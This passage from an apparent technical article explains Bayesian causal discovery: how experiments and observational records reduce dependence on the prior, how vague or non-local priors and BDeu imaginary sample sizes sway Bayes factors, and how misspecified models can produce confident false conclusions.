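| 1,000,000 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.009 |

The investigator who starts with a probability of 0.9 reaches 0.996 after 1,000 observations, while the one who starts at 0.1 needs about 6.6 million to reach the same probability. The gap between them narrows to 0.08 much earlier, after 10,000 observations, but a trial with a few hundred patients would leave them far apart.

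No mixture of the two kinds of data changes the 1/√N rate, although the experimenter can improve the constant. The Bayes factor against X→Y grows roughly in proportion to the value at which the experimenter sets X, if the relation stays linear that far out. Setting X to 20 instead of 2 would make this Bayes factor almost ten times as large, but it would not help rule out Y→X.

### Setting the effect instead of the cause

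Forcing a barometer's needle to a new position doesn't change the air pressure, whether or not the needle responds to pressure. No number of such experiments can therefore distinguish a working barometer from a broken one, but watching the needle for a few days without touching it would.

In the same way, if the experimenter only ever sets X, then Y→X and "no arrow" predict the same results, as in the middle row of the exercise table. Their posterior odds stay at their prior odds. Observational data can separate these two graphs but cannot separate Y→X from X→Y, so an investigator needs both kinds of data. If X is really the effect, the exponent is

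D = ½η ln(s/u) + ½ ln[1 − η²w²v / (ηs + (1 − η)x²)].

It is zero at η = 0, where there are only experiments, and at η = 1, where there are only observations. (In the statement of their theorem, Lungu and colleagues print η/2 in place of an exponent η, which would make the rate negative when all the data are observational. The formula above is the one that their proof yields.) For the running example, the exponents are as follows:

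| Observational share η | Exponent if X is the cause | Observations worth an 81-fold change | Exponent if X is the effect | Observations worth an 81-fold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 6 | 0.03 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.13 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 18 | 0.13 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 42 | 0.08 | 53 |
| 1 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 | No number is enough |

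If all observations cost the same, an investigator who knew that X was the cause would use only experiments here. An investigator who doesn't know the causal direction can get the best result in the worse of the two cases by using about 65% observational data, which gives exponents of 0.33 and 0.14.

But experiments usually cost much more than records, and Lungu and colleagues also consider a fixed number of experimental cases. Adding records then helps whether X is the cause or the effect, up to a limit. When there are so many records that the observational distribution is known, each experimental case in the example contributes about 1.10 nats if X is the cause, up from 0.80 without records, and about 1.15 nats if X is the effect, up from zero.

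Observational data can speed up learning even when X is the cause and all cases cost the same, but only if the experiment sets X well within its usual range and the effect is neither very weak nor very strong. In the example, with X set to 0.25, the exponent rises from 0.030 with no observational data to 0.044 when they make up a third of the sample. The observational data show how much Y normally varies, so the drop in variation is visible when X is held nearly constant. Setting X to a more extreme value would help far more.

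Another solution is to experiment on each variable in turn, as Cooper and Yoo did in simulations. They drew pairs of variables from a 37-variable network an expert had built to model problems during anaesthesia, and kept 81 pairs that had no common cause. They set one variable of the pair in half of the experimental cases and the other variable in the rest. They gave each of the three graphs a prior of 1/3 and used parameter priors under which observational data favour neither direction. The table shows the average posterior probability of the wrong graphs.

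| Data | 29 related pairs | 52 unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 500 observational cases | 0.693 | 0.106 |
| 500 experimental cases | 0.300 | 0.089 |
| 500 of each | 0.209 | 0.071 |

The unrelated pairs have smaller errors, although by the theorems their doubt should shrink more slowly, because some of the arrows in the related pairs are weak. In 11 of the 29 related pairs the correlation was very weak, and with a few hundred cases the posterior mostly favoured no arrow. For the same reason, the average error for related pairs was slightly higher with 500 observational cases than with no data. When Cooper and Yoo increased the observational data to 50,000 cases, the error for 10 of those 11 pairs settled at one half, because the data showed that an arrow existed but not which way it pointed. An exponential rate with a tiny exponent can thus be slower than 1/√N over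 any sample that an investigator is likely to collect.

Adding observational records to a small experiment also improved predictions of what an intervention would do. For related pairs, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.056 with 50 experimental cases alone, 0.015 after 300 observational cases were added, and 0.019 with 500 experimental cases alone. In this network, observational records could therefore replace most of the experimental cases, but not all of them.

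### More than two variables

Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian causal discovery*, find the same contrast in graphs with any fixed number of variables. They study observational data and assume that every variable's noise is normal with the same known variance. This strong assumption makes the direction of every arrow identifiable without experiments, so the only question left is how fast the posterior converges.

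How quickly experiments remove the influence of the prior depends on whether the true graph is maximal, meaning that any further arrow would create a cycle. This happens when every pair of variables already has an arrow between them. Lungu and colleagues prove that doubt about the true graph falls exponentially if the graph is maximal, and otherwise no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

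The proof separates the rival graphs by whether they can reproduce the true distribution. A graph that lacks or reverses a true arrow cannot, so it fits worse by a fixed amount per observation and its probability falls exponentially. A graph with all the true arrows and one extra can fit perfectly if the extra arrow's strength is near zero, so only the ½ ln n penalty counts against it.

Almost all graphs belong to the slow group. With three variables, 6 of the 25 graphs are maximal. With ten, about 3.6 million of the 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs are maximal, or roughly one in a trillion. An investigator with a uniform prior over graphs should therefore expect the slow rate.

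However, the uncertainty that declines slowly is only about superfluous arrows in the causal graph. The estimated strengths of these arrows also shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so this uncertainty has little effect on predictions about interventions.

In a further theorem, Lungu and colleagues assume that every arrow, if present, has a strength of exactly 1. The doubt then falls like e^(−n/2) for every graph, maximal or not, and about nine observations offset an 81-fold change in prior odds. Without this assumption the rate is slow because the absence of an arrow is hard to establish when an arrow could be arbitrarily weak. An investigator who could rule out very weak effects in advance would recover the exponential rate.

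The simulations generated 50,000 observations from a maximal graph of three variables, with arrows of strength 1.77, −0.35 and 0.26. The logarithm of the doubt fell slowly along a straight line, as the theorem predicts. The closest rival graph reverses the weakest arrow, and the divergence formula gives a difference of about 0.002 nats per observation between the two. Changing the prior from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect as about 2,000 observations. In an experiment that set the cause in that pair to 2, with variances of 1, it would have the same effect as about 37.

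One test used 15 million observations generated from a graph with a single arrow of strength 1.25 and an unconnected third variable. The doubt fell slightly more slowly than 1/√n and was still roughly one in a thousand at the end.

### Sample sizes when the observational distribution is known

An investigator with a very large set of observational records may already know which variables are connected and need experiments only to find the directions of the arrows. *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the observational distribution is known exactly, that faithfulness holds and that no variables are hidden. The records then determine the Markov equivalence class, which gives the direction of some arrows, and the experiments have to determine the rest.

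One approach is to choose groups of variables to set so that, for every arrow of unknown direction, some group contains exactly one of its ends. For each group, the experimenter lists the possible combinations of directions for the arrows that link it to the remaining variables. Each combination, together with the known observational distribution, gives every experimental result a definite probability. The experimenter can therefore compare exact hypotheses without a prior on parameters.

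Zhou and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true combination tends to 1 as experimental cases accumulate, with doubt that falls exponentially, if every combination has a positive prior. They also give a number of cases that is enough to bring this probability to at least 1 − γ, with a chance of at least 1 − δ:

m = (2β²/D²) ln(2^((k+1)d)/δ) + (2/D) ln[2^(kd) (1 − γ)(1 − p)/(pγ)]

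Here p is the prior probability of the true combination, k is the largest number of variables in a group, and d is the largest number of arrows at any variable. D is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of two combinations. β is a limit on how far a single case can shift the log likelihood ratio between them.

The first term protects against an unlucky sample and does not contain the prior. The prior appears only in the second term, inside a logarithm. Suppose that the records in the exercise example were so numerous that the rates of 80% and 20% were known exactly. If exercise affects sleep, assigning people to exercise would produce good sleep in 80% of them. If sleep affects exercise, it would leave the rate at 50%. Then D is 0.193 and β is 0.916. With γ and δ both at 0.05, the numbers of cases are:

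| Prior for the true direction | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 198 | 15 | 213 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 38 | 236 |
| 0.1 | 198 | 61 | 259 |
| 0.001 | 198 | 109 | 307 |

Someone who starts with a prior of 0.001 needs less than 50% more cases than someone who starts with 0.9. The formula comes from a conservative inequality, so all the totals are larger than necessary, but the comparison is a fair guide to how little the prior matters here.

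This guarantee has no slow case because the observational distribution is assumed to be known. If X and Y are unrelated, the investigator can already conclude from the unlimited records that there is no arrow, a conclusion that took millions of observations in the earlier table. With finite records, the investigator would still have some doubt about weak arrows, and experiments would reduce it only at the 1/√N rate.

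Zhou and colleagues spread the prior evenly over all the graphs in the equivalence class. In simulations with random graphs of five to seven variables, their method needed far fewer experimental cases than three other methods to reach the same number of wrong arrows, and it also did well on graphs with 20 variables. Two of the other methods came from work that assumes unlimited data from each experiment, so they were at a disadvantage when data were scarce.

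### Thousands of possible arrows

Geneticists now run experiments on hundreds of genes at once, so there are thousands of possible causal arrows but only a modest number of cases for each gene. Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, tested how much the prior matters at this scale. Their experiments shift a gene's activity without fixing it, so its usual causes still affect it. The method uses the size of the shift to estimate the gene's total effect on every other gene.

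One simulation study used 50 variables, which allow 2,450 possible arrows, with 100 experimental cases for each variable and 5,000 control cases. Its method estimates a prior probability for each arrow from the data. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method finds, and is 1 for a perfect result. In graphs whose arrows were placed at random, the method scored 0.875 with its estimated prior and 0.876 with a prior based on the true graph, so with this much experimental data, the better prior barely improved accuracy.

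A prior of the wrong general type still did harm. In graphs where a few hub variables had most of the arrows, a prior that allowed for hubs gave a score of 0.894, with an average of 48 mistaken or missing arrows, while a prior designed for scattered arrows gave 0.809, with 83. Using the hub prior on graphs with scattered arrows slightly improved the score with 50 variables but greatly reduced it in larger graphs. A prior of the wrong type shifts the log-odds of many arrows in the same direction. The shift makes no difference where the evidence for an arrow is strong, but among thousands of possible arrows, many always have weak evidence.

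The choice of prior also affected results on real data for 521 genes. When Han and colleagues divided the cells from one genome-wide experiment into five parts and compared the arrow probabilities from each, the correlation was 0.85 with the hub prior and 0.69 with the other. The hub prior also gave better agreement between two independent experiments, with a correlation of 0.57. They take this as evidence that a few genes regulate many others. That is plausible, but a prior that pushed every analysis towards the same hubs would also make the analyses agree, so agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy. Nobody knows the true graph for these genes, so the comparison can't show how many arrows are real.

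## Whether a vague prior on effect size is neutral

A very wide prior on the size of an effect can strongly favor the causal graph without that effect. An investigator who knows little about the size may choose such a prior to be neutral. It barely changes the estimate of the effect, but it can turn evidence for the effect into strong evidence against it. In a large sample, the parameter prior affects the odds between two graphs only through a constant, which a strong effect soon outweighs, but a very wide prior can make that constant enormous.

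### Estimating an effect and testing for one

Suppose a trial measures how much each of 100 patients improves on a drug, relative to a known baseline. The improvements have a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.25, which is z = 2.5 standard errors above zero. The investigator gives the true average effect a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With n patients and an observed average of x̄, the posterior mean is

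x̄ × nτ² / (1 + nτ²).

With τ = 1, the prior counts as one extra patient who did not improve, and the estimate is 0.2475. With τ = 100, the estimate is 0.25. The prior's effect on the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/n, so with 1,000 patients the difference between these estimates would be about a tenth as large.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this to smooth models with a fixed number of identifiable parameters, provided the model is correct and the prior has a continuous, positive density around the true values. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width that depends on the model and the sample size but not on the prior. Changing the prior typically moves the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/n. The posterior's width shrinks only as 1/√n, so the change becomes small relative to the remaining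 uncertainty as n grows.

The width of a vague prior affects a test of "no effect" against "some effect" much more than it affects an estimate. A wide prior has nearly the same density, c, at every effect size that fits the data. In estimation, c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels. In a test, c multiplies the marginal likelihood of "some effect" but not that of "no effect", which has no parameter to average over. Making the prior ten times wider cuts c to about a tenth, which divides the Bayes factor for "some effect" by about ten.

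### One trial, opposite conclusions

The exact Bayes factor takes two steps. If there is no effect, the observed average has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If there is an effect, the average varies both because the effect is unknown and because patients differ, so its variance is τ² + 1/n. Dividing the second density by the first at the observed average gives the Bayes factor for an effect:

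[1/√(1 + nτ²)] × exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

The exponential measures how much better an effect fits the data, and with z = 2.5 it can't exceed e^3.125, or about 22.8. The first factor is a penalty that keeps growing with τ.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor | Probability of an effect, from 0.5 | Estimate if there is an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 5.5 to 1 for an effect | 0.85 | 0.21 |
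| 1 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect | 0.69 | 0.248 |
| 2.26 | even | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 for no effect | 0.19 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 44 to 1 for no effect | 0.02 | 0.250 |

In 1957 Dennis Lindley pointed out a related conflict between Bayes factors and significance tests. If z stays at 2.5, the p-value stays at 0.012 however large the trial is, but the Bayes factor for no effect grows like √n. M. S. Bartlett replied that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that dependence on this width makes the answer "much more arbitrary" (Cousins, 2013, *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*). The two observations make up the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. Both follow from the penalty, which is close to τ√n when that product is large.

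Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that whenever z is above 1 or below −1, exactly one prior width τ makes the Bayes factor equal 1, and every wider prior favours no effect. In one of Lovric's examples, with 50 observations and z = 2, the Bayes factor slightly favours an effect when τ = 0.8 and slightly favours no effect when τ = 1.5. The reversal is small. If the probability of an effect starts at 0.5, it rises only to 0.55 under the first prior and falls only to 0.40 under the second. No normal prior with mean 0 could have given more than 2.2 to 1 for an effect from those data. With z = 3 and 100 observations, the Bayes factor can reach 18 to 1 for an effect, and reversing it takes a τ above 9.

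A vague prior causes more trouble in large samples. With 5,000 patients and z = 1.96, Lovric finds that the Bayes factor for no effect is 10.4 when the prior standard deviation τ is 1 and 20.7 when τ is 2, but only 0.62 when τ is 0.05. The observed average is 0.028 standard deviations. It is more probable if there is no effect than under a prior that makes large effects likely, but less probable than under a prior concentrated on tiny effects.

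### How much data a wider prior costs

If the drug's true effect is δ standard deviations, each patient adds δ²/2 to the log Bayes factor on average. Widening the prior tenfold subtracts ln 10, or 2.3. Offsetting that takes about 1,840 more patients when the effect is 0.05, 115 when it is 0.2 and 18 when it is 0.5. The exact numbers are slightly larger because the penalty also grows with √n. Offsetting a hundredfold widening takes only about twice as many patients. In the earlier experiment on two variables, which yielded 0.45 nats per case, five more cases would offset a tenfold widening.

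Widening the parameter prior tenfold has almost the same effect as dividing the prior odds by ten. An investigator who gives an effect a probability of 0.5 and sets τ to 100 will reach nearly the same posterior as one who gives it a probability of 0.01 and sets τ to 1, even though the first prior looks open-minded and the second looks very sceptical.

When there is no effect, a wide prior lets an investigator reach the right conclusion with fewer patients, but it adds no evidence. If the average improvement among 100 patients is exactly zero, the Bayes factor for no effect is 10 with τ = 1 and 1,000 with τ = 100. With τ = 1, the investigator would need a million patients to reach 1,000. The same constant favors "valid" in Lelova and colleagues' test of adjustment sets, where the rival hypothesis has the vague prior.

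Some investigators go further and use an improper prior, which has the same density at every value from minus to plus infinity. This prior cannot integrate to 1, so its density is an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels in estimation, and such priors often give sensible estimates. In a test, the Bayes factor is proportional to the constant, so it has no definite value. If the investigator instead uses wider and wider normal priors, the Bayes factor for an effect approaches zero whatever the data are. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats the paradox partly as a warning about improper priors in tests.

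### Whether the penalty is deserved

Defenders of the Bayes factor call the penalty an Ockham factor because it favours the hypothesis that makes the more precise prediction. With τ = 100, "some effect" gives average improvements between −0.5 and 0.5 a probability of only 0.4%. Someone who truly held that prior should be surprised by an average improvement of 0.25 and should take it as evidence for the hypothesis that predicted a value near zero.

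The arithmetic in this defence is correct, but almost nobody holds such a prior. If the outcome were blood pressure with a standard deviation of 15 points, τ = 100 would mean that changes of 1,500 points were unremarkable. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result is a paradox only for people who accept the common fallacy that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. The trial refutes a hypothesis about huge effects, and the investigator mistakes this for evidence against the modest effect that people had in mind.

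Lovric draws a stronger conclusion, that Bayes factors for testing a hypothesis of exactly no effect may be unsuitable as default measures of evidence. That follows if "default" means that nobody has to think about the scale of the effect, but not if the analyst can say which effects are plausible. In the trial above, every τ between 0.2 and 1 gives a Bayes factor between 2.2 and 5.5 in favour of an effect, so the evidence is modest throughout that range.

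Even experts can find it hard to justify the prior's scale, τ. Cousins explains that particle physicists often take an exact null hypothesis seriously and look for new forces of unknown strength, so their τ may be thousands of times their measurement error. A result five standard errors from zero, the usual standard for a discovery, would favour a new force unless that ratio exceeded about 270,000. A result three standard errors from zero would favour the null once the ratio exceeded about 90.

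### Default priors and what they assume

A unit-information prior carries as much information as a single observation, which in the trial means τ = 1 and gives a Bayes factor of 2.2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which omits the prior and applies a penalty of ½ ln n for each extra parameter, gives nearly the same answer, 2.3. Under the unit-information prior, the drug's effect could easily be as large as the ordinary variation between patients. Few treatments work that well, so this default favours no effect when real effects are small.

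A weakly informative prior uses general knowledge of a field to exclude absurd values. If nearly all drugs of this kind have effects below one standard deviation, τ = 0.5 is reasonable, and the Bayes factor is 4.0. To choose such a prior, the investigator must know the units and have some experience of similar treatments. Popular software defaults to a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707, which puts half its probability on effects smaller than 0.707 standard deviations. In Lovric's example with 50 observations and z = 2, this default gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1.

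Non-local priors assume that a real effect has some minimum practical size, so their density falls to zero as the effect approaches zero. The normal moment prior, for example, multiplies a normal density by the square of the effect. When there is no effect, the Bayes factor for no effect then grows like n^1.5 instead of √n. Offsetting an 81-fold change in prior odds therefore takes about 19 times as much data, compared with 6,561 times under √n growth.

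Non-local priors do not remove the dependence on scale, however, and very wide ones make it worse. If the most probable effects under the moment prior are ±0.25, the Bayes factor from the trial is 7.3 to 1 for an effect. At ±0.5 it is 2.5 to 1 for an effect, at ±1 it is 2.4 to 1 against, and at ±10 it is about 2,100 to 1 against. The tenfold widening from ±1 to ±10 therefore shifts the Bayes factor towards no effect by a factor close to 1,000.

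*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) therefore combines non-local priors with a curve showing how the Bayes factor changes with the prior, instead of reporting a single Bayes factor. In the trial, readers who expected an effect of 0.25 and readers who expected an effect of 1 could each find the Bayes factor for the effect they expected. The curve addresses a more precise question than whether there is an effect, but anyone who needs one probability must still decide how plausible each effect size is.

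Other recent work likewise recommends reporting a range. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that guidelines for Bayesian analyses regularly ask researchers to recalculate the Bayes factor under several priors. This is quick in simple models but can take an impractical amount of computation in complex ones, and the paper offers a method that needs less. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) adds a worst case by giving the rival hypothesis whichever prior makes the observed data most probable. The result is the smallest Bayes factor that the favoured hypothesis could have.

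By the same reasoning, the evidence for an effect in the trial is at most 22.8 to 1 under any parameter prior. The evidence for no effect has no such limit, because someone can always choose a wider prior. A range is therefore informative only if the investigator fixes the widest and narrowest plausible priors before seeing the data.

### Imaginary cases and the number of arrows

In a causal graph, adding an arrow adds at least one parameter, so each arrow is a test of this kind. For linear graphs with normal noise, *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) uses the large-sample formula to derive a threshold for the correlation between two variables, given the other causes, above which the score adds an arrow. With the ½ ln n penalty alone, the threshold is about 0.21 for 100 cases and 0.03 for 10,000. A tenfold wider prior on the arrow's strength would raise these to about 0.30 and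 0.037. The wider prior therefore makes the score miss fewer additional arrows as data accumulate, although the penalty it adds stays the same.

For variables with a few possible values, the usual score is BDeu, a version of the BDe score that spreads its imaginary cases evenly over all combinations of values. The investigator chooses only the total number of imaginary cases, called the equivalent sample size, α. Heckerman and colleagues described this number in the BDe score as a "gain control" because the score moves away from the investigator's prior graph faster when the number is smaller. A small α therefore seems like a modest prior that leaves the data free to add arrows.

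In *On the Dirichlet Prior and Bayesian Regularization* (2002), Steck and Jaakkola prove nearly the opposite. As α approaches zero, the score chooses the graph with no arrows if the data set is large enough to contain every combination of values. The 20 people in the exercise example, 8 of whose 10 exercisers and 2 of whose 10 non-exercisers sleep well, show the pattern:

| Imaginary cases (α) | Bayes factor for an arrow |
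|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 4.8 |

With a tiny α, the prior puts almost all its probability on rates near 0 and 1, meaning that either everyone in a group sleeps well or nobody does. Because the data contradict this, the prior lowers the probability of the data under both graphs. It does so twice in a graph with an arrow, once for each group, but only once in a graph without an arrow. Each tenfold cut in α therefore divides the Bayes factor for the arrow by ten, as a tenfold widening of the prior does in the normal example. In very small data sets with many missing combinations, the effect can reverse, so that a tiny α favours as many arrows as possible.

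A large α causes a different error. Suppose that among 100 people, 10 are left-handed, 10 play chess and one is a left-handed chess player, so the two traits are independent. The Bayes factor is about 6 to 1 against an arrow between them when α = 1, but about 28 to 1 in favour when α = 100. With α = 100, the prior adds 25 imaginary people to each of the four combinations, which turns counts of 1, 9, 9 and 81 into 26, 34, 34 and 106, and these combined counts show an association. Steck (2012), in *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure*, proves that this happens in general when α is large and both variables are far from evenly distributed.

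In *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki searched for the best-scoring graph in 20 public data sets at many values of α. The table shows four of their results and one from Steck and Jaakkola's study of Wisconsin high-school students.

| Data | Cases | Variables | Imaginary cases (α) | Arrows in the best graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 1,484 | 9 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 34,000 | Every number from 0 to 36 |
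| Liver | 345 | 7 | 0.01 to 13 | 1 to 8 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 11 | 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 15 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 28, 29, 31, 33 |
| Students | 10,318 | 5 | 5, 50 to 500, 1,000 | 6, 7, 8 |

The breast cancer result reflects a near tie. Silander and colleagues calculate that raising α from 1.00 to 1.02 changes the log Bayes factor for one arrow from −0.09 to 0.02. If the arrow's prior probability is one half, its posterior probability rises only from about 0.48 to 0.50. Reporting only the best graph makes this tiny change look like a cause appearing or disappearing. Predictions can also stay much the same when the arrows change. In the student data, the average prediction error for new students was 0.045 with α = 5 and 0.040 with α = 100, a difference smaller than its standard deviation of 0.006. Steck and Jaakkola nevertheless found that only the graph with the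 larger α had a sensible causal interpretation.

### Choosing the number of imaginary cases

One remedy is to let the data help choose α. Silander and colleagues compared averaging over α values from 1 to 100 with picking the α that gave the data the highest marginal likelihood. For each of the 20 data sets, both methods selected the same graph. The best α ranged from 2 to 51, which suggests that the common choice of 1 is slightly too small. If α must be chosen in advance, Silander and colleagues suggest using the average number of values per variable.

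Steck explains that the best α is small when variables are strongly related or unevenly distributed, because the prior's evenly spread imaginary cases then conflict with the data. The best α was about 50 in three of the data sets, which showed neither pattern strongly, and between 2 and 13 in the rest. Choosing α this way uses the data twice, to set the prior and to score the graphs, which departs from strict Bayesian practice. When there are many cases, though, it does less harm than choosing an arbitrary value.

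Other researchers change the score. *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (Ueno, 2012) argues that the BDeu prior expresses a belief in even distributions rather than ignorance, and proposes a version of the score without the terms most sensitive to α. *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (Scutari, 2017) recommends the BDs score for sparse data, where many combinations of causes never occur. BDs assigns imaginary cases only to combinations that occur in the data. BDeu also assigns them to the others, where they have no effect, so it compares graphs with different effective amounts of prior information.

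In one of Scutari's examples with 12 cases, a third cause adds no information to the two already in the graph. With α = 1, BDeu favours the extra arrow by 1.35 to 1, and in a variant of the data it disfavours the arrow by about 10 to 1. BDs gives even odds both times. But BDs uses a prior that depends on which combinations of the causes' values appear in the data, and it may score Markov equivalent graphs unequally until the sample is large.

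For any fixed α, BDeu finds a correct structure as the sample grows, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of the BDeu Scores in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2016). With a limited sample, the investigator can calculate the probability of each arrow at several values of α instead of reporting one best graph. Steck expects these probabilities to depend on α too, but the calculation separates arrows that are probable at every reasonable value from those that are probable only at some. An experiment would be most useful for testing the second group.

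## What happens when the true causal structure is not among the hypotheses

The calculations of how fast experiments identify a causal graph assume that the true graph is among the investigator's hypotheses. If it isn't, more data usually still remove the influence of the prior, but investigators may come to agree on something false.

### Berk's theorem

The law of large numbers makes evidence accumulate for a true hypothesis, and it also ranks false ones. Let p be the true distribution, and let q and r be two false hypotheses. As observations accumulate, the average log Bayes factor per observation for q over r approaches

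D(p‖r) − D(p‖q),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is even slightly closer to the truth than r, its odds against r grow exponentially, however far both are from the truth.

Suppose that half of all patients recover without treatment and that a drug raises the rate to 0.6. An investigator considers only two hypotheses, that the drug does nothing and that it raises the rate to 0.75. Their divergences from the true rate are 0.020 and 0.054 nats, so each patient adds 0.034 nats on average in favour of "no effect". The odds in favour of "no effect" are about 900 to 1 after 200 patients and about 24 million to 1 after 500, even though the drug works.

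Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on the hypotheses closest to the truth among those the prior allows. The prior then affects the result only by ruling hypotheses out. Several hypotheses can tie for closest, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down among them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies such ties as rival "narratives", such as one in which a worker's ability explains her results and another in which her circumstances do.

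Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) gave counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* showing that the result can fail when its conditions are not met. Bayesian inference can fail even in ordinary linear regression, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They simulated data whose noise varied in size from case to case and analysed them with models that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to progressively worse models with more variables, which would be extra arrows in a linear causal graph.

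### Certainty about a false arrow

The investigator who left Cheryl's potassium deficiency out of the hypotheses became nearly certain that her migraines cause her to eat bananas, although the deficiency causes both. The table shows how badly each hypothesis fits at its best parameter values, in nats per set of days, where a set has one day of each kind named in the column heading. On experimental days, a coin toss decides either whether Cheryl eats a banana or whether someone triggers or prevents a migraine.

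| Hypothesis | Diary only | Diary and banana experiment | Diary and both experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraines cause banana-eating | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Bananas cause migraines | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| No link | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Hidden common cause (not listed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis "migraines cause banana-eating" fits both the diary and the banana experiment perfectly. After 100 days of each kind, the Bayes factor for it over "bananas cause migraines" has a geometric mean of about 1,800. If these are the only two serious contenders, investigators who initially gave it probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 will now typically both give it more than 0.99. The data have washed out their priors, but both investigators are wrong. Anyone who relied on their conclusion and treated Cheryl's migraines to make her eat fewer bananas would find that she ate just as many.

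No statistical test on these data could reveal the mistake, because the false hypothesis reproduces their distribution exactly. Adding "hidden common cause" to the list of hypotheses is not enough to correct it. That hypothesis and "migraines cause banana-eating" can produce the same distributions for both the diary and the banana experiment, so the Bayes factor between them levels off. If they have the same parameter prior over those distributions, the Bayes factor is 1. An investigator who starts with a probability of 0.01 for a hidden cause and 0.33 for "migraines cause banana-eating" then ends at about 0.03 for the hidden cause, however long the study runs.

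An experiment that triggers migraines can distinguish "migraines cause banana-eating" from a hidden cause. If the diary is long, the first hypothesis predicts bananas on 65% of days with a triggered migraine and 12% of days without one. The true figure is 26% for both. Each experimental day adds about 0.2 nats of evidence for the hidden cause, so 22 days offset an 81-fold difference in prior odds.

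### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

If the investigator runs the migraine experiment but never lists the hidden cause as a hypothesis, the two causal directions tie, as the last column of the table shows. The log Bayes factor between them has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still moves at random, and its standard deviation grows like the square root of the sample size. Which direction the posterior favors is therefore a matter of chance. With 100 days of each kind, one direction has a posterior above 0.99 about one time in five. This happens about two times in three with 1,000 days of each kind, and nine times in ten with 10,000.

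The tie depends on running the two experiments equally often. With more banana experiments, "migraines cause banana-eating" fits better, and with more migraine experiments, "banana-eating causes migraines" does. Two laboratories that run different mixes of experiments could therefore become certain of opposite conclusions. Economists find the same dependence in people who learn from the results of their own actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth for the mix of actions taken.

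In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied ties because Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees routinely give posterior probabilities near 100%, even to trees that contradict each other. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its best tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions.

In a simple example, a coin is fair but the only two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The data contain no information in favour of either, yet the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of samples of 1,000 tosses, 9% of samples of 10,000 and 0.9% of samples of a million. If two people give one of the hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, both will give more than 99% to the same hypothesis in about 86% of samples of 10,000.

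Bayesian inference reliably favors a slightly better hypothesis only in very large samples. When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, still had a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of samples of 1,000 tosses. Such errors occurred in more than 1% of samples at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They did not occur when both hypotheses were on the same side of the truth, as 0.4 and 0.42 are.

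The posterior swings to 0 and 1 only if the hypotheses make different predictions even at their best-fitting parameter values. Suppose an investigator compares "the drug helps" with "the drug harms", leaving out "no effect", and the drug does nothing. The best-fitting effect is zero under both hypotheses. With the right model for the noise, the posterior probability that the drug helps is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. If the investigator assumes too little noise, values near 0 and 1 become more common.

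Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species whose lineages all split at a single point, then compared the three evolutionary trees in which the species split in pairs, none of which was true. The simulated DNA changed faster at some positions than at others, but the analysis assumed equal rates. As their theory predicted, when the sequences were long, one tree usually had nearly all the probability, and which tree it was varied between data sets.

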